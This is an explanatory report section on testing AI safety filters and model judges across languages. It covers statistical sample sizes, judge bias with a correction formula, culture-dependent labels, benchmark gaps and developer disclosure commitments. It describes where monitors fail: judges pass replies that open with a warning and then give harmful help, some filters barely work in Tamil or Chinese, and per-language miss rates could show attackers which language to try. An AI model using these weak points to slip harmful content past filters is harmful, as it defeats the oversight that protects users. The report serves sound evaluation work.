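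| System | False positives: best to worst | Expected by chance | Misses: best to worst | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

For both safety filters, shuffling produced differences in false positives as large as the observed ones. The differences in misses are real for all four systems, though most of the toxicity classifier's 35.7-point difference could have arisen by chance.

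When the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 messages per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The operator needs a full sample for each result it reports, so testing ten languages for two kinds of error and five kinds of harm takes 20,000 messages, even at 200 per combination. A smaller test can still reveal a severe failure, but it can't rank the languages reliably. The language that looks worst in a smaller test will usually show a smaller gap when tested again on new messages.

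### When a model marks the test

Testing an output filter requires deciding which of an assistant's replies were harmful. Many researchers use another language model for this, since having native speakers read thousands of replies is slow and expensive. If that model is less accurate in some languages than in others, its mistakes can look like differences in the filter's accuracy.

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful in two languages. A judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful in both, but it recognises 95% of the harmful replies in the first language and only 60% in the second. It will report harmful rates of 10.4% and 6.9%, so the language it reads badly will look safer. If native speakers label a sample, the tester can estimate the judge's share of correct detections s and its share of false alarms f in each language, and correct the measured rate m:

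true rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the second language this gives (6.9 − 1) / (60 − 1), or 10%. The correction requires a separate human-labeled sample for every language, and it becomes very imprecise when s is close to f.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* measured how often a model judge and human annotators disagree. Government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open assistants, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili.

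These disagreements are as large as the differences the exercise was meant to measure. Human annotators put both assistants' results in every language within about 10 to 15% of their English results. A judge that disagrees with people on nearly a fifth of Japanese replies could hide a real difference of that size or produce a false one. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, so relying on the judge alone would have made the assistants look safer than they were.

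The ranking of languages is less certain. Prompts designed to get around safeguards caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, and the Cantonese test didn't include any. Most languages had only a few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Judge models are better at recognising a refusal than at recognising harm. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two judge models label four assistants' replies to harmful requests in mixtures of English, Chinese and Spanish in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. Two people then labelled 185 of the replies. The judges matched the final human labels on 182 and 183 of these for whether the assistant had refused (kappas of 0.92 and 0.95), and on 178 and 177 for whether the reply gave useful help with something harmful (kappas of 0.78 and 0.76). The margins of error overlap,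 but an earlier pilot showed the same pattern more strongly.

In that pilot, one judge rated 6.4% of an assistant's replies unsafe and the other rated 17.4% of the same replies unsafe. Yet their estimates of the effect of changing the language of one part of the request were close, at 11.5 and 9.9 points, when a request counted as unsafe if either of two replies was unsafe. A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still give a fair comparison if it is equally so in every language. That condition is doubtful for languages with less text than the three in this pilot, which all have plenty. In the test of African languages described earlier, the judge was much less reliable in Amharic than in Swahili.

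Judges also err in different directions in different studies. In the 185 replies that people checked, each judge mislabelled six or seven harmless replies as unsafe and only one unsafe reply as harmless, the opposite of the pattern in the government exercise. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge will mislabel harmless replies more often than unsafe ones.

### When the right answer depends on the place

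Even native speakers can't give a prompt one correct label if law or custom differs from place to place. One prompt in the government exercise tested whether an assistant would help to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators of the Cantonese version applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. If a filter allowed the request, the original label would count that as a miss, even though it was correct under Canadian law.

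Indirect refusals cause a similar problem for tests of assistants. Annotators found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejection, and attributed this to politeness in those cultures. A judge that looks for an explicit "I can't help with that" could count such a reply as compliance.

Some harms have no counterpart in the English lists. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. SafetyBench excludes a category of political questions because the Chinese and English answers differed systematically. Keeping those questions would have counted political disagreement as filter error.

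Differences in label quality can make filters score higher in a low-resource language than in English. In a series of hate speech competitions, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, an Indian language with very little digital text, and 0.81 in English. Annotators had agreed far more often on the Bodo labels, with a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.37 for English.

Wrong labels matter most when error rates are low. If 2% of the messages labelled harmless are really harmful, a filter that makes no mistakes will appear to have a false positive rate of 2%. Native speakers should therefore read every apparent false positive and a sample of the messages that passed. The tester can report results separately for messages the speakers disagree on, instead of forcing a majority label.

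### What existing benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, along with ten tests of general ability. Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measured errors on harmless text, and seven did not measure them at all. Eighteen did not account for dialects or mixed languages. Only seven focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten tests of general ability. Researchers therefore have methods for collecting native text in these languages but have seldom used those methods for safety benchmarks.

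These scores are judgments about how well each benchmark covers a subject. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of the 37 works, the two reviewers gave the same score only 51% of the time. Their scores were within one point on the three-point scale 92% of the time, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any benchmark's individual score.

Five benchmarks measured errors on harmless text. One of them tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks often look strange. These filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed languages.

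Results by language can show misses just as clearly. On a benchmark built for Singapore, the WildGuard filter had an F1 score of 79% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2% in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67% in Singlish and 0.1% in Chinese. People in Singapore use all three languages on the same service, and a single average would have hidden that the filters barely worked in some of them.

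### What developers have undertaken

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory*. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* describes one commitment as a clear but nonbinding requirement to run multilingual evaluations, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also calls the commitments voluntary. The wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* is looser. Under it, organisations and governments collaborate on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, which a company could do without publishing its own filter's errors.

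The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, published more specific advice in July. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and advises developers to validate model judges separately in each language and to report results by language, dialect or script, and type of harm. It also recommends testing the assistant and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the assistant, the filters or both. For deliberate attacks, it recommends testing a wider range of languages than ordinary use would justify.

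The brief offers guidance but makes no commitments, and it leaves standard disclosure rules to future work. Disclosure currently varies. Astroware published both error rates by language group for HaloGuard. BabelGuard's developers published only a combined F1 score for each language, and Microsoft lists the eight languages it specifically tested its main text filters in.

Developers have good reason to keep some test messages secret, since a question about making a weapon can itself contain dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum proposes publishing methods and aggregate results while withholding sensitive items. A developer could still list, for each language, the threshold, the number of harmless and harmful messages, the errors of each kind and who wrote the messages. Publishing the miss rates carries a risk, because an attacker could use them to choose which language to try first.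 A developer worried about this could publish only the false positive rates and show the miss rates to an outside auditor.
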